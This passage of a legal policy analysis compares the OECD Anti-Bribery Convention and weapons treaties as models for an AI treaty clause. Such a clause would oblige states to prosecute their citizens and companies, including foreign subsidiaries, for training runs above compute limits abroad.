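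The Harvard Sussex Program published the text in December 1998. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union legal working group in January 2002, and Britain listed the idea that April among 11 measures against biological weapons. In November the British Foreign Office said it was ready to see the draft taken forward. The drafters hoped a group of states would propose it to the UN General Assembly, whose legal committee could then negotiate a final text, but no group did. About six years later, the *Commentary* still named only the Netherlands and Britain as having publicly taken note of it.

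The program reissued the draft in 2011, and the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* says only that the draft "may in future provide an impetus" for such a law. No government seems to have formally rejected it. Resolution 1540 may have reduced the urgency in 2004 by giving governments a quicker way to act against terrorists without exposing their own officials to foreign courts.

Other treaties include parts of the idea. The Terrorist Bombings Convention, which opened for signature in 1998, requires states to prosecute or extradite people suspected of attacks with toxic chemicals or germs, but it doesn't cover what armed forces do in their official duties. A 2005 protocol on shipping places a similar requirement on states for people suspected of knowingly carrying biological or chemical weapons by sea. Neither would generally apply to a chemist who made nerve agents in a foreign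 laboratory and never shipped or used them.

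## Treaties that make states punish companies for acts abroad

The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on acts abroad covers individuals but not companies, largely because governments disagree about how to determine a company's nationality. The best evidence on whether a treaty can make states punish companies comes from a treaty on bribery. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) obliges its parties to punish people and companies that bribe foreign officials to win business. It entered into force in 1999. All 38 OECD members, most of them wealthy countries, have joined, as have eight other countries, including Brazil and South Africa.

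Before 1997 many exporting countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, according to Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25*. The United States had banned such bribes in 1977, in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and wanted its competitors to do the same. When a country bans foreign bribery alone, its firms risk losing contracts to firms from countries that still allow it, so the OECD convention's preamble treats equivalent measures by all the parties as essential.

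### The offence and the liability of companies

Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime for any person to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign public official in order to gain business. An offer is a crime even if the official refuses it. The article also covers bribes made through an intermediary and bribes to people who work for state-owned enterprises. Parties must also punish complicity, so a manager at head office who authorises a bribe commits a crime along with the agent who delivers it. Under the OECD's official commentary, a party need not punish an authorisation that nobody acts on unless its own law already covers it.

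The convention doesn't cover officials who take bribes. The United States has since passed a separate law against foreign officials who demand bribes. It announced the first case under that law on 16 November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

Article 2 requires each party to make companies liable for foreign bribery "in accordance with its legal principles", which allows for countries whose courts cannot convict a company of a crime. Article 3 requires those countries to impose "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" non-criminal penalties, including fines. Every party must also be able to confiscate the bribe and the profits from it, or impose a fine of similar effect.

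The convention does not specify whose conduct counts as the company's. In 2021 the OECD adopted a recommendation on this question, which asks governments not to make a company's liability depend on the prosecution or conviction of an individual. It says they should either take a flexible view of how senior the guilty employee must be, or make the company liable when a top manager pays a bribe, authorises one, or fails to prevent one through poor supervision or controls. It also says a company should not escape liability by paying bribes through a related company, such as a subsidiary. OECD recommendations are political commitments and are not legally binding.

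Some national laws already punish companies for failing to prevent bribery, but not for failing to prevent weapons crimes. Swiss courts generally cannot convict a company if the guilty individual is known, but in foreign bribery cases they can if the company did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the crime. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting for it, wherever they pay the bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. British prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the bribe.

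### How far the duty to cover nationals goes

Article 4 first requires each party to take jurisdiction over bribery committed "in whole or in part" on its territory. Under the official commentary, parties should interpret this broadly and not require an extensive physical connection to the bribe. If a branch manager bribes a minister abroad and head office approved the payment by email, the home country can probably prosecute the company for what happened at home.

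If the branch manager acted alone, the home country may need to rely on nationality, and here the duty is conditional. A party that "has jurisdiction to prosecute its nationals for offences committed abroad" must extend that jurisdiction to foreign bribery, "according to the same principles". What this requires depends on the party's existing law:

- A country with a general rule on its nationals' crimes abroad must apply the rule to bribery. It may keep the rule's usual conditions, including dual criminality.
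- A country that extends its law abroad one crime at a time must follow the principles by which it normally chooses those crimes. If it reserves the power for murder and treason, it can argue that bribery doesn't qualify.
- A country that never prosecutes its nationals for crimes abroad has no duty to begin.

For citizens, this duty is weaker than the one in Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies whatever the party does about other crimes. For companies, it is somewhat stronger, because "nationals" is not limited to natural persons. A party that already prosecutes its companies for other offences abroad would have to do so for bribery. But a party that applies nationality jurisdiction only to natural persons could argue that it need not extend it to companies, so even this convention contains no unconditional duty to punish companies for what they do abroad.

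The last paragraph of Article 4 makes up for some of this. It requires each party to review whether its jurisdiction is effective against foreign bribery and, if not, to fix it. Other parties have used their own reviews of a country's laws to press for broader ones. Canada extends its law abroad crime by crime. In 2013, after reviewers criticised its lack of nationality jurisdiction over foreign bribery, it added that jurisdiction for citizens, permanent residents and companies formed under Canadian law. Japan extended its offence to Japanese citizens abroad in 2004, and in 2024 it made Japanese companies liable for bribes that their foreign employees pay abroad. Article 4 arguably did not require either country to make these changes.

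Later treaties have copied the clause on companies more readily than strengthened the one on nationals. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires parties to make companies liable under criminal, civil or administrative law for taking part in its offences. It permits jurisdiction over nationals' crimes abroad but requires it only where a party refuses to extradite someone because that person is its national. The 1999 convention against financing terrorism is stricter. Parties must have jurisdiction over their nationals' offences anywhere, and must be able to hold a company liable if it is located on their territory or organised under their law and one of its managers commits the offence in that role. So if a manager who is a national finances terrorism from an office abroad, the home country must be able to punish the company too. This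 may be the closest that any widely accepted treaty comes to a duty to punish companies for acts abroad.

### The bar on economic and diplomatic motives

Article 5 leaves investigation and prosecution to each party's own rules, but forbids them from being influenced by "national economic interest", possible damage to relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. Neither of the weapons conventions has a similar rule. A government that shelved a case to protect an exporter or an ally would breach Article 5, though proving the motive could be difficult.

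Article 5 doesn't mention national security. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Campaigners challenged the decision in court, but the House of Lords upheld it in 2008, accepting that the office's director had acted to protect British lives. It did not decide exactly what Article 5 allows. A threat to withdraw intelligence is also a threat to relations between states, so a government can often describe the same motive in terms that Article 5 forbids or in terms that it doesn't.

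In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements about its compliance with anti-corruption rules, and paid a $400 million fine. When several countries have jurisdiction over a company, one can act after another has given up.

### How governments review one another

Article 12 commits the parties to monitor one another, which they do through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. Two other parties lead the review of each country. The examiners visit the country and hear from companies, campaigners and academics as well as officials. The group then publishes a report with recommendations. It adopts reports by "consensus minus one", according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, so the country under review cannot veto the findings. Reviews have run in rounds since the convention began and are now in their fourth.

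The reports assess enforcement as well as legislation. The group's review of Belgium, adopted in March 2025, found that the country had convicted only five people and sanctioned no companies since 2013, Belga News Agency reports. A review of Canada found that it had convicted four people and sanctioned four companies since 1999, according to Global News. The OPCW's annual table of legislation has no equivalent information.

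The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the March 2025 meeting shows how the group treats countries that fall behind. The group agreed to send letters to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, invited Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting because Danish reports were late, and judged Poland's plan for improvement insufficient. It had already sent missions to Slovenia and Peru. MLex's *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (2025) reports that the group sent a mission to Switzerland three months after the meeting and said the country risked losing its leading role unless it raised fines for companies and protected whistleblowers. The group can also warn businesses to take extra care with firms from a country that persistently fails to comply.

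The OECD Working Group on Bribery cannot fine a government or order a prosecution. The OECD partly suspended Russia in April 2022, but for invading Ukraine, not for tolerating bribery, and it kept Russia under review. The group therefore relies on embarrassing governments. This has been enough to change many laws, since a minister can point to a new statute at the next meeting, but prosecutions are harder to produce. At the March 2025 meeting, Australia reported a new offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, while the group noted with concern that Mexico had no investigations.

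### What the parties have enforced

By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative proceedings. A further 96 individuals and 128 companies had received criminal sanctions for related offences, such as false accounting and laundering the proceeds. Criminal sanctions for bribery itself average about a dozen companies a year across 46 countries, which is small relative to world trade but far more than the known cases for weapons work abroad.

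Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported a sanction of any kind for foreign bribery. Enforcement is also uneven among the other 30. In a December 2022 data release, the OECD found that 25 parties had imposed all the criminal sanctions and seven had imposed all the civil and administrative ones.

Most of the increase since 2021 came from action against companies, and the OECD links this to settlements without trial. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, for example, prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company pays and improves its controls. Criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year since. Settlements can resolve cases that might take a decade to try, but a company can settle without anyone going to prison for the conduct.

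Countries increasingly settle cases against companies together. An OECD study covers 31 cases that countries resolved jointly between December 2008 and March 2026, starting with parallel German and American settlements with Siemens (summarised in anticor.world, 2026).

These figures do not count prosecutions based on nationality. Every case involves a foreign official, but prosecutors can often base jurisdiction on a payment that passed through a local bank or a decision at head office. The convention's record is good evidence that a treaty can get companies punished for corrupt business abroad, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when every relevant act took place abroad.

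### When the United States lost interest

The United States was long the convention's leading enforcer. The group's 2020 review commended the country's "sustained and demonstrable commitment", as quoted in Law360's *Foreign Countries Have Strong Foundation To Fill FCPA Void* (2025). On 10 February 2025, President Trump issued *Executive Order 14209* (2025), which told the Justice Department to stop opening cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, unless the Attorney General made an exception. The order said that enforcement impeded US foreign policy objectives and that excessive enforcement harmed "American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security".

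Those reasons are close to the ones Article 5 rules out. Calling competitiveness a matter of national security might bring the order within the gap that the BAE case exposed. But if every lost contract counts as a security threat, the ban on economic motives has no effect.

The U.S. Department of Justice ended the pause early, on 9 June 2025, when it issued its *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Under the guidelines, prosecutors must consider whether a case involves drug cartels, a threat to national security or serious misconduct by particular individuals, and whether the bribery deprived "specific and identifiable" American entities of a fair chance to compete. A senior official must approve each new case.

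The guidelines favour cases in which American firms lost money, which is hard to reconcile with the convention's ban on considering national economic interest. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) compares the guidelines with Article 5 and notes that the Justice Department had not generally weighed American economic interests in this way before. In the guidelines' defence, every prosecutor has to set priorities, the convention sets no quota of cases, and the department says it will not target anyone because of nationality.

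The other parties could do little about it. The Justice Department stayed away from the working group's March 2025 meeting, so the State Department explained the order. Other governments expressed concern and asked the United States to report back in June, when the Justice Department returned. It returned soon after the guidelines were issued, but the pause was always meant to be temporary, so the timing doesn't show that pressure from the other parties shortened the pause.

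The department has since resolved or charged several company cases, which Segall, Drew and Sawyer (2026), in *Anti-Corruption Enforcement and Compliance*, describe:

| Date | Company | Alleged bribery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Liberty Mutual, American | Indian subsidiary paid state-owned banks for customers | No prosecution; gave up almost $4.7 million in profits |
| October 2025 | Smartmatic, based in Britain | Contracts for voting machines in the Philippines | Charged; case pending in August 2026 |
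| November 2025 | TIGO Guatemala and its parent, Millicom | Monthly payments to members of Guatemala's Congress | Deferred prosecution; more than $118 million |
| March 2026 | Balt, French | Executives of its American subsidiary bribed a doctor at a French state hospital | No prosecution; gave up about $1.2 million |
| July 2026 | Scoular, American | Payments to Mexican officials to get goods across the border | Deferred prosecution; $10 million |

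Segall and colleagues conclude that reports of the law's demise were exaggerated, though they acknowledge that cases have fallen below historical levels and that some recent ones began before 2025. Nephew (2026), however, argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and leadership. The staffing figures support Nephew. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* puts the Justice Department's specialist unit at roughly a dozen prosecutors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the same law against listed companies, announced no settlements under it in 2025 and has closed several long-running investigations.

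Cases against individuals continue. In October 2026 two former executives pleaded guilty to conspiracies to bribe Latin American officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). One of them, Jald Jensen, had faced charges since 2013, but police did not catch Jensen until May 2026, in Panama. A company that pays bribes during a lenient administration therefore still risks prosecution by a later one if the time limit has not run out.

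The United States has also stayed in the convention, though it could leave on a year's notice, and Congress has not repealed the law. Other parties can pursue many of the same companies. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe is committed to upholding anti-bribery norms without American involvement. But the reviews of Belgium and Switzerland suggest that Europe could not quickly replace the enforcement the United States used to provide.

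China, which has never joined the convention, published a draft law on cross-border corruption in August 2026. The law would cover Chinese companies and their overseas entities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026), but it would also forbid people in China from helping foreign governments enforce their own anti-corruption laws there.

### Why weapons work is harder to prosecute than bribery

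Bribes leave financial records. Prosecutors said the consulting company of Charles Finkel, the other executive who pleaded guilty in October 2026, made more than 70 payments, worth over $14 million, to a company owned by a Brazilian official's wife. Article 8 of the convention helps investigators by requiring parties to ban secret accounts and false entries in company books. A weapons laboratory's spending on staff and equipment also leaves records, but they may look like those of a pesticide maker, and prosecutors still have to prove what the work was for.

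A company that loses a contract to a briber also has a reason to come forward and may complain, whereas a secret weapons programme seldom has losing bidders. The guilty company may confess in return for leniency, as Liberty Mutual and Balt did. A company that discovered its foreign branch was making nerve agents might confess too, but any government would find it hard to let it off with just giving up its profits.

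The biggest difference between bribery and weapons cases is the host country's position. Nearly every country bans bribery of its own officials, so dual criminality rarely prevents cooperation, and the host may itself want to punish the company. Brazil settled with a Swiss banknote-printing firm in October 2026 over payments connected with its state mint. In the Balt case, American prosecutors coordinated with their French counterparts. Libya, by contrast, would hardly have helped West Germany prosecute the builders of the Libyan poison gas plant at Rabta. A government can obstruct a bribery case too, as Saudi Arabia did, but usually to protect particular officials rather than a programme it considers vital to its security.

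The convention's rules on cooperation between countries depend on that willingness. Under Article 9, parties must give "prompt and effective" legal assistance, including for non-criminal proceedings against companies, and cannot refuse because of bank secrecy. If a party assists only when the act is a crime in both countries, the convention treats that condition as met for the offences it covers. Article 10 makes bribery extraditable, and if a party refuses to extradite someone because they are its national, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors. Similar rules would strengthen the Chemical Weapons Convention's vague duty of assistance, but they would help little where the host government ran the weapons programme itself.

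Weapons work may be easier to deal with than bribery because governments have less reason to tolerate it. Bribery wins contracts for their exporters, and few governments would gain as much from a national company making nerve agents for someone else. But late enforcement is less useful against weapons. A court can still confiscate the profits from a bribe years later, while a fine imposed after someone has used the nerve agents comes too late to protect the victims.

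## Whether an AI treaty could oblige states to prosecute their firms

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a company may train, so no state yet has a duty to punish its firms for exceeding such a limit abroad. States could lawfully accept that duty, and most of the wording could come from existing treaties. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty does not include the duty, although it contains other provisions copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

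### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities' use of AI, but may choose how to address the risks from private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Parties must consider whether to ban particular uses of AI, but the convention itself bans none. It also has no provisions on criminal offences or on what nationals do abroad.

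The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the nearly identical government announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These guardrails could lead to prosecutions only if the two governments wrote them into law as specific bans.

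It is unclear whether either government wants to go that far. Soon after the September meeting, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and not become an arms-control negotiation. By contrast, Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

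Some legislators have proposed criminal bans in their own countries. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). A British bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would also create criminal offences, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of its type very rarely pass. If either country banned only work on its own soil, its companies could do the same work abroad.

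### What the draft treaties require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, has published the full text of a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

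Nobody can reliably predict a new AI system's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the upper limit.

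Four articles deal with what private people and companies do:

| Article | The party's duty | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| I | Prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence | Everyone "within their borders and jurisdictions" |
| IV | Not permit training above the limit | "Any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| VIII | Prohibit and prevent banned research | "Any entity within its jurisdiction" |
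| IX | Impose penalties for restricted research | "Domestic researchers and organizations" |

The articles plainly cover companies at home, but none mentions nationals abroad. Any duty to cover them would have to come from the word "jurisdiction", which raises the same problem as Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention. The drafters' notes support a narrow reading. In their example, Article VIII would apply where a company in one jurisdiction hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. A jurisdiction here is a place, so an "entity within its jurisdiction" most naturally means one located in the state's territory. A citizen working in another country is not obviously a "domestic" researcher either.

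The example also works only if all three places belong to parties to the treaty. If the chips are in a country outside it, that country has no duty to stop anyone from using them.

The penalties are incomplete even for work done within a party's own territory. Article IX requires parties to pass whatever laws they need to punish restricted research, but Article IV doesn't require the same for training runs above the limit, so a party could argue that it only has to shut such a run down. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer because it requires penal legislation against everything the convention prohibits.

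*Article I*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by MIRI's leaders, also requires parties to prevent development "within their borders and jurisdictions". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that parties would not have to enforce the ban on countries that had not signed, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to enforce it. A country that ignored its own citizens' work in a non-signatory country would not clearly be impeding those efforts. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to an international agency. It does not mention reporting to the state whose citizens or companies are doing the work.

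Scher and colleagues modelled their short-notice inspections, dispute procedure and withdrawal clause on the chemical treaty, and cited the American law that implements it as a precedent for controlling private industry. They do not explain why they left out its clause on nationals. They may have thought other measures would be enough, since their draft would deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty and allow parties to sabotage or bomb a dangerous project there as a last resort. Its examples of what parties should try first are trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They do not include prosecuting the people involved, which would be much less dangerous than an air strike.

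### American rules that already follow people and firms abroad

An American export rule shows how a state can cover both people and companies. Under section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, a "U.S. person" needs a licence to support the production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes any job or contract that the person knows may help, even if no goods leave the United States. The term "U.S. person" covers American citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches but not subsidiaries formed under foreign law.

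The export rule partly fills a gap in the American weapons statutes, which probably do not cover American companies' work abroad. An American company that ran a nerve agent plant through a foreign branch could still violate it, and a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the rule to Americans who help make advanced chips at plants in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The department later exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. The episode is evidence that a rule aimed at people can change what they do abroad before anyone goes to court, at least when employers have a lot to lose.

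Section 744.6 can also apply to AI training. In May 2025 the department warned that an American may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China if they know that the model will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is probably the closest existing rule to the AI clause that a treaty would need, but it depends on the customer and the purpose. An American who helped train an equally powerful model for a civilian company would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

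The Treasury's limits on outbound investment, which took effect in January 2025, bar US persons from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the data consists mainly of biological sequences. Investors must report some deals involving systems above 10^23. An American parent company must "take all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making a forbidden investment. Congress wrote limits on outbound investment into statute in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations. The 2025 rules apply in the meantime.

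The United States still applies export law to AI. According to BigGo Finance, it tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit. Earlier in 2026, it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable them, according to the online magazine Persuasion. These measures restrict foreigners' access to US technology, whereas section 744.6 restricts what Americans may do for foreigners.

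The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts AI systems on the EU market, wherever it is based. A European company that trained a dangerous model abroad and never offered it in Europe could fall outside the act.

The American rules show that a government can write a ban that covers its companies abroad, sets a numerical limit on computing power and holds parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries. But the United States made these rules alone, against particular rivals, and can license exceptions or repeal them whenever it likes. Under a treaty, it would have a duty to other governments to keep the rules.

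### Whether states may agree, and whether they would act

International law would allow an AI treaty to oblige states to prosecute their firms, since a treaty can turn a state's existing power over its nationals into an obligation. The Chemical Weapons Convention did this for individuals, and the 1999 convention against financing terrorism came close to doing it for companies.

A state could prosecute its firms for work in a country that has not joined the treaty, because a trial at home imposes no obligation on the host country. The home state's legal claim is weaker over a subsidiary formed under the host's law. Parties could agree to accept one another's claims over foreign subsidiaries, but a host outside the treaty could still protest, as European governments did over the Siberian pipeline.

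National constitutions could be a bigger obstacle than international law. The MIRI draft would restrict both research and training, and would forbid parties to assist banned research by teaching or publishing it. In the United States, a criminal ban on publishing research would face a First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues concede that the constitutionality of the American system for controlling nuclear secrets is unresolved. A clause that punished only large training runs would avoid much of this difficulty, because running thousands of chips is easier to treat as conduct than as speech.

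Whether states would carry out the duty is much less certain. About a quarter of the chemical treaty's parties still have no reported law on their nationals' work abroad, and about a third of the parties to the OECD's anti-bribery convention have never reported punishing anyone for foreign bribery. Governments would have more reason to protect offenders in AI than they had in those cases, because a leading AI company may be one of its country's most valuable businesses and a supplier to its armed forces. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

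There are two reasons to expect better results with AI. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so good laws in those two countries would cover most of the relevant companies and many of their staff. The two governments would also watch each other closely. If the United States ignored an American company's secret project in a third country, China would have a strong reason to complain and eventually to leave the treaty. Neither government would want that if it thought the danger from AI was real.

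But that advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, and considers a similar system of computing limits that each state would carry out through its own laws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, companies in many more countries could train dangerous models, and the treaty would depend on many more governments being willing to prosecute.

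### Drafting the clause

An AI clause would have to cover companies from the start. A lone chemist can make nerve agents with modest equipment, but the thousand AI chips that could complete a banned run in weeks would cost about $31 million. That estimate uses the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, which was about $500,000 for 16. If the clause covered only individuals, prosecutors could charge the engineers but not the company that paid for the run. Countries whose courts cannot convict companies could impose administrative fines, as the OECD convention allows, but these would have to be large enough to deter an AI firm.

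The clause would also need a test of a company's nationality. The least disputed approach is to oblige each party to cover every company incorporated or headquartered in its territory. Some companies would then have two home countries, which is better than having none. A foreign subsidiary is a separate legal person, so neither test would make it a national of its parent's country. The clause could cover it through the parent, by making it an offence for a company not to take reasonable steps to stop a business it controls from training a banned model. This resembles the American investment rule and Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery. It would be easier to defend against the host country's objections than India's approach of applying its criminal law to the subsidiary itself.

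The prohibited act is easier to define for training than for research. A court can decide whether a run used more than 10^24 FLOP, but it would struggle to apply the draft's ban on methods that "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". An engineer could not know in advance whether an improvement was significant enough. A fair criminal offence could cover only research that the treaty's technical body had put on a published list, or that a researcher continued after a written warning. The draft already makes that body responsible for answering researchers' questions about what is allowed.

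Even the numerical limit needs careful wording. A company might train a model with slightly less than 10^24 FLOP and then improve it in a series of smaller runs. The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for such later training but does not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a criminal law would have to. The law would also need a rule for changes in the limit, because the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days in an emergency. A company partway through a lawful run would need notice and time to stop before continuing became a crime.

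Prosecutors should not have to prove that anyone wanted to build superintelligence. The draft assumes that any unauthorized development above its limits has that aim. This assumption may be useful in disputes between governments, but in a criminal trial it would require defendants to prove their innocence. The treaty could instead require states to punish anyone who knowingly took part in unauthorized development above the limits, whatever its aim. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on producing Schedule 1 chemicals in states that have not joined it also applies regardless of aim.

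Knowledge would still be hard to prove against junior staff. An engineer who cleans training data may never learn how much computation the run will use, whereas the person who reserves the chips almost certainly knows. The law could require actual knowledge to convict ordinary employees but allow executives to be convicted for ignoring an obvious risk.

The clause must also rule out any dual criminality requirement, since a company that wanted to avoid the treaty would choose a host country without a ban. Switzerland's War Material Act already has suitable wording.

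A duty to refer cases to prosecutors would make it harder for a government to pass a law and then ignore it. As in the OECD convention, economic interest and relations with other states should play no part in the prosecutors' decision. The treaty would also need to exclude preserving a national lead in AI, because a government could otherwise call protecting its leading company a matter of national security. Governments are unlikely to give up national security altogether as a reason not to prosecute, but they might accept a duty to tell the other parties in confidence whenever they relied on it.

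The final choice is who reviews the results. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China decides by consensus whether a party has broken the treaty, so either country could block a finding about its own companies. The OECD's group on bribery avoids this by letting the country under review speak but not veto. With only two members, that rule would have each government's record judged by its main rival, so the review would need more countries. Reviewers would also need evidence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules on frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. Audit records would help reviewers judge whether a government had good reason to drop a case.

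With these choices, a clause could read roughly as follows:

1. Each party shall make it a crime for any person knowingly to conduct, direct, finance or assist an unauthorized training run above 10^24 FLOP, counting together all runs that train the same model.
2. Each party shall apply this law to acts wholly or partly on its territory, and to acts anywhere by its citizens and by companies incorporated or headquartered there, irrespective of the law of the place where they act.
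3. Each party shall punish a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent such a run by a business it controls, wherever that business is.
4. A party that has credible evidence of an offence shall submit the case to its prosecutors without delay, unless it extradites the suspect. Economic interest, relations with other states, the suspect's identity and competition in AI shall not influence the decision.
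5. Each party shall report its investigations and their outcomes every year. The other parties shall review the reports, and the party under review shall have no veto.

Countries that cannot convict companies would need an exception allowing equally severe non-criminal penalties.

### A banned training run through a foreign subsidiary

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An AI company incorporated and headquartered in a country that has joined (the home country) sets up a subsidiary in one that has not (the host country). The subsidiary trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a thousand H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a thousand could finish this run in about two months.

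The lead researcher is a citizen of the home country who has moved to the host country. Two engineers are citizens of a second party to the treaty and work remotely, one from a house in that country and the other from a flat in the home country. The data centre's manager is a citizen of the host country and works there. Executives at the parent's head office approved the plan and paid for it. All of these people know the size of the run.

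The result depends on which existing text the treaty's drafters copy:

| Who acts, and where | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological review conferences | Resolution 1540 | OECD convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher, in the host country | Home country must cover | Home country is asked to cover | Host must cover | Home country must cover only if its existing principles extend that far |
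| Engineer in the second party | Second party must cover | Second party must cover | Second party must cover | Second party must cover |
| Engineer in the home country | Home country and second party must cover | Home country must cover; second party is asked to | Home country must cover | Home country must cover; second party's duty is conditional |
| Data centre manager, in the host country | Nobody | Nobody | Host must cover | Nobody clearly |
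| Subsidiary | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Host must cover | Home country and second party arguably must cover |
| Parent, at head office | Home country must cover | Home country must cover | Home country must cover | Home country must cover |

A clause modelled on the chemical treaty would cover the lead researcher, but the home country would have no clear duty to prosecute. The parent company would also be liable, because its executives approved and financed the run from home. But if the subsidiary's managers had planned the run themselves and paid for it from its revenue, the parent might have committed no crime.

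Under the wording used by the biological review conferences, the home country would only be asked to apply its law to the lead researcher. That wording would not cover the subsidiary, which is not the home country's national. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, the binding part of that model, would still oblige the home country to apply its law to the parent company and to the engineer in its territory.

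An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would bind every UN member, including the host. The host would have to ban the run and enforce the ban against the subsidiary and everyone at the data centre. The home country would have to cover what happened at head office, but would have no duty to cover its citizen's conduct abroad. The approach could fail if the host's government had authorized the project, because the subsidiary might then not count as a non-State actor. The United States or China could also veto the resolution.

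The OECD model suits the companies best. The home country would have to punish the parent for authorizing the run, regardless of the economic cost. The model also covers offences committed partly on a party's territory, so prosecutors could argue that the subsidiary committed part of its offence in the home country through the engineer in the flat. The case against the lead researcher is weaker because the host has no ban, and if the home country normally requires dual criminality, it may keep that condition.

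The five-paragraph clause above would cover the lead researcher without conditions, and would make the parent liable for failing to stop the subsidiary even if head office had played no active part. It would not cover the manager, who is a citizen of the host country. To do that, the treaty would also have to oblige parties to try or extradite foreign suspects who later enter their territory, as the Harvard Sussex draft does.

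### Ways round the clause

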